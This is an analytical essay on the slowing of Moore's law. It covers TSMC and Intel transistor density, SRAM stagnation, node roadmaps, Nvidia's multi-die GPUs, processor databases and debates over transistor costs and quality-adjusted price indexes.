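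These dates mark the start of volume production, and most chips use older nodes. Nvidia and AMD, for example, skipped the 20 nm generation and, according to Flamm, moved to 14 and 16 nm in 2016, five years after their first 28 nm graphics processors. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips accounted for 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 33% for 3 nm and 28% for 5 nm (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

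### Gelsinger's three years

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in a 2023 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that transistors were now doubling closer to every three years than every two, according to Sims in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*. He admitted that the "Golden Age" of Moore's law was over and named the cost of factories as a central reason.

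Gelsinger's figure of three years fits the long averages well. Intel's peak density doubled every 3.3 years between 2012 and 2025, and TSMC's logic density has doubled about every 3.1 years since 2015. But those averages combine a fast period and a slow one. TSMC's doubling time was less than three years before 2020 and has been about six years since, so anyone who uses Gelsinger's figure to forecast density from today is assuming that growth will speed up again.

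It is also unclear whether he meant density. In the same talk he said that Intel hoped to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by the end of the decade, which would be a doubling roughly every two years. A company can reach such a target by putting more dies in each package.

### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

The slowdown is much worse for SRAM than for logic. At the 2022 meeting of the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a conference where chipmakers present new processes, TSMC revealed that the SRAM cell on N3E was exactly as large as the one on N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) concluded that SRAM scaling appeared to have "completely collapsed", while logic was still roughly on its historical trend. The judgement about logic now looks generous, but the one about SRAM has held up:

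| TSMC node | Volume production | Area of the densest SRAM cell |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | 0.027 µm² |
| N5 | 2020 | 0.021 µm² |
| N3 | 2022 | 0.0199 µm² |
| N3E | 2023 | 0.021 µm² |
| N2 | 2025 | 0.021 µm² |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | below 0.017 µm² |

Intel's SRAM cell has shrunk to the same size as TSMC's, from 0.024 µm² on Intel 4 to 0.021 µm² on 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. Two companies with different processes have stopped at the same size, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the cell itself rather than in TSMC's process.

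TSMC has still fitted more memory into a given area without shrinking the memory cell. TSMC's *Memory* lists a 2025 paper in which the company's engineers raised N2's SRAM density to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous node. They did this by improving the design of the whole memory block, which also contains the circuits that read and write the cells.

SemiWiki gives 25.0 megabits per square millimetre for the 7 nm node, so density has risen 1.52-fold since then. Smaller cells account for a factor of 1.29 and better use of the area around them for about 1.19. Little more can be gained from the surrounding area. A block completely covered by cells of 0.021 µm² would hold about 48 megabits per square millimetre, and the N2 design already reaches about 80% of that maximum. Moore's 1975 analysis concluded that "cleverness" was running out for the same reason. Jim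 Handy, a memory analyst quoted by Design & Reuse, thinks the new type of transistor in the 2 nm generation lets SRAM "scale better than in other generations", though the gain so far has been modest and follows a complete stall.

A14's smaller SRAM cell would end the stall. In October 2026, 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), a Chinese news report, described it as a rumoured breakthrough after eight years and put the reduction at over 19%. The figure comes from TSMC. Its paper for IEDM 2026, which it is due to present on 12 December, gives a cell size below 0.017 µm², according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). A reduction from 0.021 to 0.017 µm² is 19%.

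This is a larger shrink than SRAM has had since 2020, but it barely changes the long-run trend. Making each cell 19% smaller fits 24% more cells in the same area, and that would take eight years, from N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028. At that rate, density would double every 26 years.

As logic shrinks and memory does not, memory takes up a growing share of each chip. If a designer moved TSMC's standard mix of circuits from N5 to N2 and only the logic shrank, logic would go from 50% of the original area to 26%, and the same amount of SRAM would go from 30% of the chip to 39%. Further improvements in logic density would then affect a smaller part of the chip, so average density would grow more slowly even if logic density kept improving at the same rate. Designers can avoid part of this slowdown by moving memory onto a separate die made on an older node.

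### The next nodes

Manufacturers announce new nodes years ahead, so near-term density gains are partly predictable. TSMC planned to start mass production of A16, its successor to N2P, in the fourth quarter of 2026. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) lists an 8% to 10% increase in chip density for A16. A gain of that size one year after N2 amounts to a doubling time of seven to nine years. Much of the gain comes from moving the power supply to the back of the chip, which frees space for signal wires on the front.

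TSMC plans to start producing A14 in 2028, with at least 20% more logic density than N2. If production starts in the middle of that year and the gain is 20%, the doubling time from N2 to A14 will be about ten years. Based on TSMC's record and plans, logic density will grow about 2.3-fold in the eight years from N5 to A14. At the pace of 2015 to 2020, it would grow about 17-fold. A slowdown this large and long is hard to attribute to a few unlucky years. TSMC's plans could turn out wrong, but companies seldom announce less than they expect to deliver.

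For later years there are only roadmaps. The 2026 roadmap from Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, lists nodes down to 0.3 nm by 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*).

Imec's schedule says little about density. If A14 counts as 1.4 nm and names keep falling by about 30% each time, there are four more nodes between 2028 and 2038: 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 nm. What that means depends on how much each one adds:

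| Gain in density per node | Growth from 2028 to 2038 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold, as from N2 to A14 | 2.1-fold | 9.5 years |
| 1.6-fold, as from N5 to N3E | 6.6-fold | 3.7 years |
| 2-fold, as in the textbook pattern | 16-fold | 2.5 years |

So even if the whole roadmap comes true on time, density growth could be anywhere from severely slowed to nearly as fast as before. Shilov reports that imec now emphasizes the size of logic cells as the source of density, which fits the recent record. Engineers can shrink a cell by rearranging its transistors and wires even when they cannot bring the gates much closer together.

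Imec expects one large change in transistor layout at 0.7 nm, where it thinks complementary field-effect transistors (CFETs) will become viable. Logic cells need two opposite types of transistor, which now sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Intel has built CFET inverters, the simplest logic circuits, with gates 45 nm apart, according to the VLSI Symposium's summary of a 2026 paper. This shows that CFETs can be built, but a two-transistor inverter is far simpler than a processor with billions of transistors.

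### Density without smaller cells

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, already relies on stacking. Manufacturers deposit hundreds of thin layers on a wafer and etch deep holes through all of them. Each hole then becomes a column of memory cells, one per layer. The same few patterning steps produce the whole column, so each additional layer is fairly cheap.

A flash memory chip that Micron introduced in 2022 has 232 layers and about 4.9 billion cells per square millimetre of its memory array. Each cell is a transistor that stores three bits. The cell density is about 20 times the estimated peak transistor density of Intel's 18A logic process, but each layer holds only 21 million cells per square millimetre, not much more than the peak for Intel's 22 nm logic in 2012. Flash cells are much larger than modern logic transistors, and nearly all of the chip's density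 comes from the number of layers.

The growth in flash memory density easily counts as Moore's law if the law is about components per unit of chip area. If the law is about shrinking components, flash stopped following it when manufacturers began stacking memory cells. The first definition seems better, since Moore forecast how many components would fit on a chip and did not require them to be in a single layer.

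However, stacking does not guarantee a steady doubling time. With cells of a fixed size, density is proportional to the number of layers, so if manufacturers added a fixed number of layers each year, each doubling would take longer than the last. Going from 1 layer to 232 gives almost eight doublings. A paper at the 2026 VLSI Symposium describes a way to go beyond 1,000 layers by bonding separately made wafers, which would add about two more doublings.

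Logic is much harder to stack than flash. Its transistors need complicated wiring instead of a repeating column, and they switch constantly, so the lower layers produce heat that has to escape through the upper ones. A CFET has two levels of transistors, which at most doubles density, and doubling it again would take four levels.

Manufacturers can also stack finished dies. Micron sells its 232-layer flash in packages of 16 dies, which hold 16 times as many cells per square millimetre of circuit board as a single die would. But the package also contains 16 times as much silicon, so stacking raises the transistor count without changing the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon.

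## Transistors per chip since 2010

TSMC's logic density has doubled only about every six years since 2020, yet the transistor count of Nvidia's largest AI chips still doubles about every two. Extra silicon makes up the difference. Because one product can now hold several dies, the identity for the count needs another factor:

transistor count = transistor density × area per die × number of dies

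As before, the growth rates of the factors add up to the growth rate of the count.

### More silicon in each product

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a mask, and a standard machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, which do much of the world's AI computing, came close to that size in 2017. Nvidia got around the limit, starting with its Blackwell generation of 2024, by building each GPU from two dies joined by a fast connection (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

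Splitting a chip in two also reduces waste. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have none is about e^(−DA). With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, for example, 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would be perfect, but only 20% of dies twice that size. A manufacturer can throw away the bad dies before joining the good ones, so it gets more than twice as many working products from the same silicon. (Real losses are smaller, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.)

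Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die. Its successor, the B200 of 2024, has 208 billion on two. Nvidia has not published the area of the B200's dies, but each is about as large as a machine can print, so 800 square millimetres is a reasonable estimate. The increase then splits as follows:

| | H100 | B200 | Multiplied by | Share of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
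| Number of dies | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Area per die | 814 mm² | about 800 mm² | 0.98 | −2% |
| Transistors per mm² | 98 million | about 130 million | 1.32 | 29% |
| Transistor count | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6 | 100% |

The count grew fast enough to double every year and a half. Density alone would have taken about five years to double it.

Transistor counts on Nvidia's chips grew for different reasons at different times. The 2013 K40 had 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, and the 2017 V100 had 21.1 billion on 815 square millimetres.

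| Step | Count | Density | Area per die | Number of dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 (2013) to V100 (2017) | 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold | no change |
| V100 to H100 (2022) | 3.8-fold | 3.8-fold | no change | no change |
| H100 to B200 (2024) | 2.6-fold | 1.3-fold | no change | 2-fold |
| All three steps | 29-fold | 10-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |

Over these eleven years, the transistor count doubled every 2.3 years and density doubled every 3.3. Most of the growth came from density, but Nvidia could not have kept up this pace without using larger dies and then adding a second die.

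Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, has 336 billion transistors on two full-size dies and two smaller input/output dies. That is 4.2 times the H100's count, a doubling every 1.9 years. Each large die has at most 168 billion transistors (if the smaller dies have none), so the count per large die has taken at least 3.7 years to double.

For the transistor count to keep doubling every two years while density doubles every six, the silicon in each product would have to double every three years, or grow tenfold in a decade. Starting from the B200's 1,600 square millimetres, that would be about 16,000, a third of the area of the plate-sized chip that Cerebras cuts from a whole wafer. Cerebras has shown that products this large are possible. Its second version, from 2020, has 2.6 trillion transistors, 48 times as many as the Nvidia A100 of the same year. TSMC made both on 7 nm processes. The Cerebras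 chip is less dense than the A100 and has more transistors only because its area is 56 times as large.

Higher density can still greatly increase the number of transistors on a chip without a larger die. According to Digital Trends, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card has more than twice the transistors of the RTX 3090 on a die of similar size. Part of that increase came from changing supplier, because Nvidia moved from Samsung's factories to TSMC's between the two cards.

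*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) argues that transistor density is a more meaningful measure than the number of transistors per chip. Density is the better measure for judging manufacturing technology, but the count still shows how large a single processor can get.

### What counts as one chip

The jump from one die to two looks more sudden than it was because people counted earlier multi-die products differently. Nvidia's K80, from the same generation as the K40, carried two GPUs on one circuit board. A fairly slow switch connected them, and software treated them as two processors, so most tables list the K80's transistors per GPU. The B200's two dies behave as one processor, so their transistors are counted together.

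Packages with several chips also existed long before today's AI chips. In 1993 IBM's POWER2 processor had 23 million transistors spread over eight chips in one module, while Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million on a single die. Counting whole packages today but single dies in 1993 gives faster growth than counting either one throughout.

### The case in 2019 that the count had not slowed

In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) made the most thorough case that Moore's law was still on track. They collected data on every CPU (a computer's main processor) and GPU that they could find from Intel, AMD and Nvidia since the start of 2000, a total of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. When they plotted transistor counts against release dates, the counts still seemed to be growing exponentially for both kinds of chip.

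Sun and colleagues did not think density explained all of the growth in transistors per GPU. They looked more closely at GPUs made by TSMC alone, because manufacturers measure their processes differently. Density rose with each new node, but not fast enough to keep up with Moore's law. The largest GPU dies were also growing, which accounted for some of the remaining growth. Sun and colleagues expected GPU makers to start putting several dies in one package, as CPU makers already had, because the share of working chips was falling. Nvidia did this five years later.

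The evidence was good for GPUs but incomplete for CPUs. Intel stopped publishing transistor counts with its seventh generation of Core processors, and Sun and colleagues lacked important data for 2014 to 2017. They concluded that CPUs were still on the old trend because AMD had recently started to make large, high-end processors again. Some of these, such as AMD's Threadripper, had several dies in one package, and Sun and colleagues counted each package as one chip. The first Threadripper, from 2017, had two working dies of 4.8 billion transistors each, so it counted as 9.6 billion. This rule is sensible because a programmer can use such a package like a single chip, but it means that the CPU trend continued partly because AMD packages had replaced single Intel dies in the data. Sun and colleagues also judged the trend by looking at the plot, without estimating a doubling time or testing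 whether the growth rate had changed.

Non-specialists made a simpler version of the case that year, using Karl Rupp's popular chart of processor data. The transistor counts on the chart still followed a steady line, although OpenAI had already written about Moore's law in the past tense. Single-thread speed, which is how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions, had nearly stopped improving, but Moore's law is not about that. People who discussed the chart pointed to two new developments that could keep the count rising: the first Cerebras chip, which was far above the trend, and chiplets, which are small dies that manufacturers make separately and then connect.

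This view was reasonable in 2019. TSMC's logic density was still doubling about every two years, and it slowed sharply only after 2020. But it would have been a mistake to treat the chart as evidence about the next decade. Wafer-sized chips and chiplets add transistors by using more silicon, so they gave no reason to expect density to keep growing.

### The MIT processor database

The newest evidence points the other way. It comes from a public database of CPUs and GPUs that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released on 17 November 2026 at the Supercomputing 2026 conference (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, and his colleague Zachary Schmidt had started collecting CPU data about five years earlier, at first to show engineers at Sony PlayStation how computing was changing. They built on older collections,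 including Rupp's. In 2024, Koomey and Neil Thompson of MIT agreed to discuss combining their efforts. MIT wants the database to cover specialised chips as well.

Koomey wrote in *What's next for computing?* (2026), a post published a month before the release, that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that data through 2025 prove it. His graph of CPUs from 1975 to 2025 shows the geometric mean of transistor counts for each year, a straight regression line through the whole period, and a second line for doubling every two years. Neither of his posts gives the number of processors or separate doubling times for earlier and later years, so the claim rests on the graph.

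Two straight lines can't show that growth has slowed. If the regression line is less steep than the two-year line, CPUs have on average grown more slowly than Moore's rate, which could have been true at a constant pace since 1975. Growth has slowed only if the slope itself has fallen. These two hypothetical histories of the same fifty years show the difference:

| Doubling time, 1975–2005 | Doubling time, 2005–2025 | Final count compared with doubling every two years | Did growth slow? |
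|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | 2.2 years | one-fifth | No |
| 1.75 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 times | Yes |

The first history ends far below Moore's line even though its growth never slows, and the second ends above it despite slowing sharply. The test for a slowdown on Koomey's graph is therefore how the yearly means lie around the regression line. If growth has slowed, the means should tend to be above that line in the middle decades and below it at both ends.

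Our World in Data says transistor counts have doubled approximately every two years for more than 50 years, which need not contradict Koomey. If counts doubled every two years for forty years and every three years for the next ten, the average doubling time would be 2.14 years, which most people would round to two.

An automated analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), tested for a change of slope using the microprocessors in Wikipedia's table of transistor counts from 1970 to 2026. Over the whole period, the doubling time was 2.12 years (95% interval 2.05 to 2.20). Splitting the data at the median year gave a doubling time of 2.08 years for the earlier part and 2.44 for the later part. That is a 15% fall in the growth rate, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time if the slope had never changed.

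This is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it does not show that growth held steady. The median year is a neutral place to split the data, but if the slowdown began later, the second part mixes years of fast and slow growth. Transistor counts also vary widely among the later chips. The straight line explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of the count in the earlier part but only 35% in the later part, and with that much scatter, even a sizeable change in slope is hard to detect.

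### Average chips and record chips

The scatter comes largely from the variety of processors now made. In 2012 alone, Intel's new processors ranged from an Atom for phones with 432 million transistors to a Xeon Phi for supercomputers with 5 billion. At two years per doubling, transistor counts would take seven years to grow that much. So the slope depends on which chips one includes.

Koomey uses the geometric mean, which is the average of the logarithms converted back into a number of transistors. It keeps a few giant chips from dominating, so it represents the typical chip model well. But it can change when the mix of models changes. Suppose that half the models in one year have 10 billion transistors and the other half have 1 billion, which gives a geometric mean of 3.2 billion. Two years later, both kinds have twice as many transistors, but only a quarter of the models are large. The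 geometric mean is then 3.6 billion, which implies a doubling time of nearly twelve years, even though the transistor count of each kind doubled in two years.

Ordinary buyers may also have no use for more transistors. In 2011 Intel made a four-core processor with 1.16 billion transistors on 216 square millimetres. The 2012 version, made on the next node, had 1.4 billion on 160 square millimetres. Density rose 1.63-fold, but the count rose only 1.21-fold because Intel used most of the gain to make the chip smaller. In chips like this the count grows more slowly than density, while in AI chips it has grown faster.

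An average over every CPU model also gives a rarely used chip as much weight as a best-seller, unless the average is weighted by sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include Thompson, criticise earlier studies of GPU performance for similarly giving too much weight to seldom-used systems.

Record chips are a better guide to what manufacturers can build, and changes in the mix of chips don't affect them. Sun and colleagues found that companies tend to use new manufacturing technology in their most expensive products first, while cheaper ones may stay on older technology. The record can therefore keep rising while the average falls behind. But the record depends on a few products and on what buyers will pay for. If Cerebras's processor counts, the record passed a trillion transistors in 2019, and Nvidia's Rubin is still well short of that.

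Missing data affect both measures. An average that runs through 2025 has to leave out the Intel processors with no published count or rely on estimates for them. Leaving them out could make growth look faster or slower than it was, depending on whether the missing chips had fewer or more transistors than the rest. Companies are also more likely to announce a count when it is impressive, which would make recent averages too high and hide part of any slowdown.

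Koomey is probably right that growth has slowed for CPUs, since density growth has slowed and makers of ordinary processors have less reason than AI companies to pay for more silicon. But his graph does not cover GPUs, and transistor counts for Nvidia's largest GPUs have kept doubling about every two years. Now that the database is public, anyone can fit separate slopes before and after 2014 and compare yearly averages with yearly records, as long as they count dies and packages consistently.

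## What a transistor costs

Nvidia has kept doubling the transistors on its largest chips partly by using more silicon, and someone has to pay for that silicon. Moore's forecast of 1965 was about cheaper components as well as more of them, but the number of transistors on a chip does not determine what each one costs. Flamm connects density to cost with an identity:

cost per transistor = cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

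"Good" silicon is the area that ends up in working chips, so a factory that ruins fewer chips lowers the first factor, the cost per area of good silicon. The second factor, the area per transistor, is one divided by density. In logarithmic terms, the cost per transistor falls at the growth rate of density minus the growth rate of cost per area.

Flamm's figures for the yearly fall in transistor cost follow from this identity if the cost per area stays constant and each node halves the area of a transistor. With a new node every three years, the yearly factor is the cube root of ½, or 0.794, which is a fall of 21%. With a new node every two years, it is the square root of ½, or 0.707, which is a fall of almost 30%.

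More expensive silicon reduces the saving and can cancel it. For a node that fits 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area:

| Rise in cost per area | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|
| None | Falls 38% |
| 30% | Falls 19% |
| 60% | None |
| 80% | Rises 13% |

### The wafer that never came

New nodes have always made silicon more expensive to process, because they need more steps and better machines. For decades, manufacturers offset this by moving to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each step over more chips. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one. From 1983 to 1998, the processing cost per area of silicon rose by 5.5% a year. The cost per area of working chips rose more slowly, because the share of chips that worked was increasing, and Flamm treats that cost as roughly constant.

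The last such change came around 2002, when Intel began using 300 mm wafers at its 130 nm node. In 2005 the company expected to move to 450 mm wafers at 22 nm, which would have increased the area 2.25-fold again. It introduced 22 nm chips in 2012 without them, and the larger wafers never arrived. Intel's 2015 figures for investors show how costs developed in the meantime:

| Node | First product | Cost per area (130 nm = 1) | Cost per transistor (130 nm = 1) |
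|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.11 |

From 2002 to 2012 the cost per transistor fell by about 16% a year, roughly half the textbook rate of 30%. Most of the shortfall arose because Intel cut the area per transistor by 38% at each node instead of 50%. At that rate, costs would have fallen by only 21% a year even if silicon had not become more expensive. The rising cost of silicon accounts for the rest of the shortfall.

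### Intel's two versions of its history

Intel had given investors a different account in 2012. Flamm compares the yearly falls in cost per transistor that the two versions imply, using more exact launch dates:

| Step | 2012 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 130 to 90 nm | 32% | 12% |
| 90 to 65 nm | 30% | 16% |
| 65 to 45 nm | 28% | 18% |
| 45 to 32 nm | 18% | 14% |
| 32 to 22 nm | 18% | 13% |
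| 22 to 14 nm | – | 19% |

The 2012 version shows a clear slowdown after 45 nm. The 2015 version shows no slowdown, because costs fall slowly until the last step, to 14 nm, where they fall fastest. Flamm thinks Intel probably stopped measuring the area per transistor on real chips and switched to a theoretical figure that leaves out some of the space taken up by wiring. That could explain the rapid fall at 14 nm, but it should also have made the earlier falls look faster, and they look slower. If he is right about the switch, the 38% cut in area per node is a theoretical figure too.

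Intel also forecast in 2015 that the cost per transistor would fall by another 41% at 10 nm. With a launch at the end of 2017, that would have been about 15% a year. (Flamm gives 21%, which fits a launch in late 2016.) The chips arrived two years after the 2017 date, which reduced the rate to 9.7% a year, or less if the troubled process missed its original cost target.

### Prices of memory, wafers and processors

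Manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so Flamm also looked at prices. In a competitive market, prices should eventually fall about as fast as costs do. He found slowdowns in all three of the largest markets he examined:

| Product | Earlier yearly change in price | Later yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, Korean export prices | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Flash memory, Korean export prices | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
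| Wafers from contract manufacturers, adjusted for quality | −16% (2005) | −8% (2010) |
| Intel desktop processors, adjusted for quality | −50% (2001–2004) | −3.5% (2010–2014) |

Each series has a weakness as evidence about costs. By 2011 three companies made 80–90% of the world's DRAM, so they may have kept more of any saving for themselves. The wafer prices, from a study by Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, stop in 2010, before Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that their manufacturing costs were falling much more slowly or not at all.

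Processor prices are the least direct measure of transistor costs. In the early 2000s they fell much faster than manufacturing costs could have, because chip performance was also improving. After 2010 they fell more slowly than Intel's reported costs. Intel was trying to raise its profit margins at the time, and its main rival, AMD, was weak. The drop in the rate of price decline from 50% to 3.5% therefore overstates how much the decline in costs slowed. Still, weaker competition alone is unlikely to have slowed price declines in all three markets.

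### Processors that kept getting cheaper

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found no slowdown. By their preferred measure, the price of Intel's desktop processors fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, the same rate as from 2000 to 2004. The official American price index fell by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

The disagreement is about quality adjustment. If this year's processor costs the same as last year's but is faster, a price index should count that as a price cut. The official index tracked the price of each model from one period to the next. This works if sellers reduce the price of old models when better ones appear. Intel used to do this. Every model it launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of its models from 2010 to 2012 did.

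Intel had started to release improved models at the same price as the old ones. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of a $182 processor that Intel replaced in 2017 with a faster one at the same price. A price index that only follows existing models records no price change.

Byrne and his co-authors instead compared different models using a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on quality. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted

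ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × D

where D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient d shows how much the price of a given level of performance changed. They measured performance with SPEC, a set of standard test programs, and used prices only from a model's first four quarters on sale. Intel might have been giving large customers secret discounts on older models, which would make the list prices misleading.

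They also ran the regression with technical features in place of SPEC scores, including clock speed, the number of cores (the processing units on a chip) and the amount of built-in memory. The yearly falls in price were:

| How the index accounts for quality | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Technical features | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Following the same models (official index) | 48% | 26% | 6% |

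Byrne and colleagues rejected the features version because it implied that processors did not improve between 2010 and 2013, even though test scores kept rising. They think it gave too much weight to clock speed, which had stalled.

### The charge of omitted variables

Flamm objects that a test score leaves out too much. A chip's price depends on its production cost as well as its usefulness, and two chips with the same score can differ in cores, memory and power use. If the regression omits these differences, their effect on price can appear as a change over time. Flamm demonstrated this with a simulated market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10. A regression that included only speed and date estimated a fall of $75.

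Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, tested the objection on real chips for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official index. They found three Intel processors with nearly identical SPEC scores of 71 to 73, priced at $117, $339 and $999. The chips had two, four and eight cores, but this score measures the speed of one task at a time, so extra cores hardly affect it. When Sawyer and So changed the regression, the estimated fall in price for 2009 to 2013 changed dramatically:

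| Measures of quality in the regression | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| SPEC score for one task at a time | 45% |
| SPEC score for many tasks at once | 30% |
| Both scores and seven technical features | 9% |
| Average over all 512 combinations of these measures | 14% |

The method behind the 42% figure gave the fastest fall of all 512 combinations, probably because of its coefficient b. This was about 2.6 for these years, meaning a chip with twice the score cost about six times as much. Expensive chips also have more cores and memory, so the regression probably attributed the value of those features to the score. With this coefficient, the method counted a 10% gain in speed as a 28% gain in quality.

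Byrne replied to an earlier version of this work in *Discussion of "A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors"* (2017). He argues that a regression should use test scores or technical features, but "not both", because once the features are included, the score captures only odd differences between otherwise similar chips. Sawyer and So's full regression supports him on this point, since it links a higher score for single tasks to a lower price. But Byrne also recommends including power consumption alongside test scores, so he seems to accept that performance alone is not enough. He says there is a consensus that the slowdown happened, but debate about its size.

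Flamm and Byrne also disagree about hidden discounts. Flamm found that the relationship between retail prices and Intel's list prices did not change after 2006, which suggests that list prices had not become a worse guide to what buyers paid. Byrne points out that the industry sold 371 million PC processors and 364 million PCs in 2011, so very few processors can have gone to retail customers. Nobody outside the industry knows what the large computer makers paid.

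A simpler check suggests a slowdown. Adams and Sawyer report that the average performance score of Intel processors priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 10% a year. This is close to the 11% a year that Sawyer and So estimated for 2009 to 2017 with the method that the Bureau adopted in January 2018. A 42% fall is also hard to reconcile with the price of computers. According to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Byrne and his co-authors admitted that official computer prices had fallen slowly, but suspected that those figures might be wrong too. The old official index probably did miss some improvement, as they argued, but much less than they estimated.

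### Did costs stop falling at 28 nm?

A stronger claim is that the cost per transistor has not fallen since the 28 nm node, which TSMC was mass-producing by 2012. Zvi Or-Bach made this argument in 2014. He ran MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google later presented a chart in which the cost of 100 million transistors stayed flat or rose after 28 nm. A marketing director at Samsung's contract-manufacturing business said in 2015 that transistors had become more expensive at 14 nm.

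Intel's figures contradict this, since they show the cost per transistor falling by 38% between 22 and 14 nm. Both could be true, because the cost depends on how many chips a company makes. Before production starts, the company has to design the chip and buy a set of masks for printing it. Flamm cites estimates of $270 million for designing an advanced chip at 16 or 14 nm and $10–18 million for the masks. From his figures, processing a 14 nm wafer costs about $8,000. With $284 million in fixed costs, the total per wafer is:

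| Wafers made | Fixed cost per wafer | Total cost per wafer | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $56,800 | $64,800 | 88% |
| 50,000 | $5,680 | $13,680 | 42% |
| 500,000 | $568 | $8,568 | 7% |

Fixed costs are much lower at older nodes. Design, for example, costs about $170 million at 32 or 28 nm and under $30 million at 90 nm. A company that needs few chips may therefore pay more per transistor at a new node even when Intel, which shipped hundreds of millions of processors a year, pays less. The 28 nm claim is too broad if it covers every manufacturer. But Google is a large customer, so fixed costs may not fully explain Shah's chart.

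Some evidence on prices suggests otherwise. Byrne, Hamins-Puertolas and Harnish (2024), in a set of preliminary slides called *Transistors All the Way Down*, estimate how many transistors factories produce and compare this with sales. They find that price declines for processors have slowed recently, but prices for other logic chips, including graphics chips, have fallen faster. However, the average price across many factories can fall when production moves from very old nodes to 28 nm, even if costs have stopped falling at the newest nodes.

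### Rock's law

Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, is that the price of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 the price had reached about $14 billion. Two more doublings would have brought it to $56 billion by 2023, but 3DTested puts the cost of leading-edge factories at $20–30 billion. The price has therefore risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts, although the comparison is rough because factories differ in size. A single machine for printing the finest circuits costs about $200 million.

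The factory cost per transistor depends on transistor density as well as the price of the factory. Suppose factory costs double every four years, as Rock's law predicts, and each factory processes the same number of wafers. Over four years, the factory cost per transistor halves if density doubles every two years, but rises by 26% if density doubles only every six. Rising factory costs were therefore fairly harmless while density grew quickly, but they become a serious problem when density growth slows.

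High factory costs also reduce the number of competitors. GlobalFoundries, a contract manufacturer, gave up developing its 7 nm node in 2018, which left only Samsung, Intel and TSMC working on logic chips below 10 nm. GlobalFoundries said most of its customers had no plans for 7 nm chips. Demand for older nodes was strong enough that the industry was adding capacity for 200 mm wafers, which Flamm calls unprecedented.

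### Wafer costs against density in 2025

In October 2025 G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, who had championed Moore's law for over forty years, declared it dead. He argued in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that manufacturing has become so complex that the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than transistor density. If he is right, each new generation of transistors is more expensive per transistor than the last, because the cost of a transistor is the cost per area divided by the density.

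TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, but its density figures show how fast costs would have to rise for Hutcheson to be right. Between the N5 node of 2020 and the N2 node of late 2025:

| What becomes denser | Growth in density | Yearly rise in cost per area that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1.9-fold | 13% |
| A whole chip with logic, memory and analogue circuits | about 1.4-fold | 6% |

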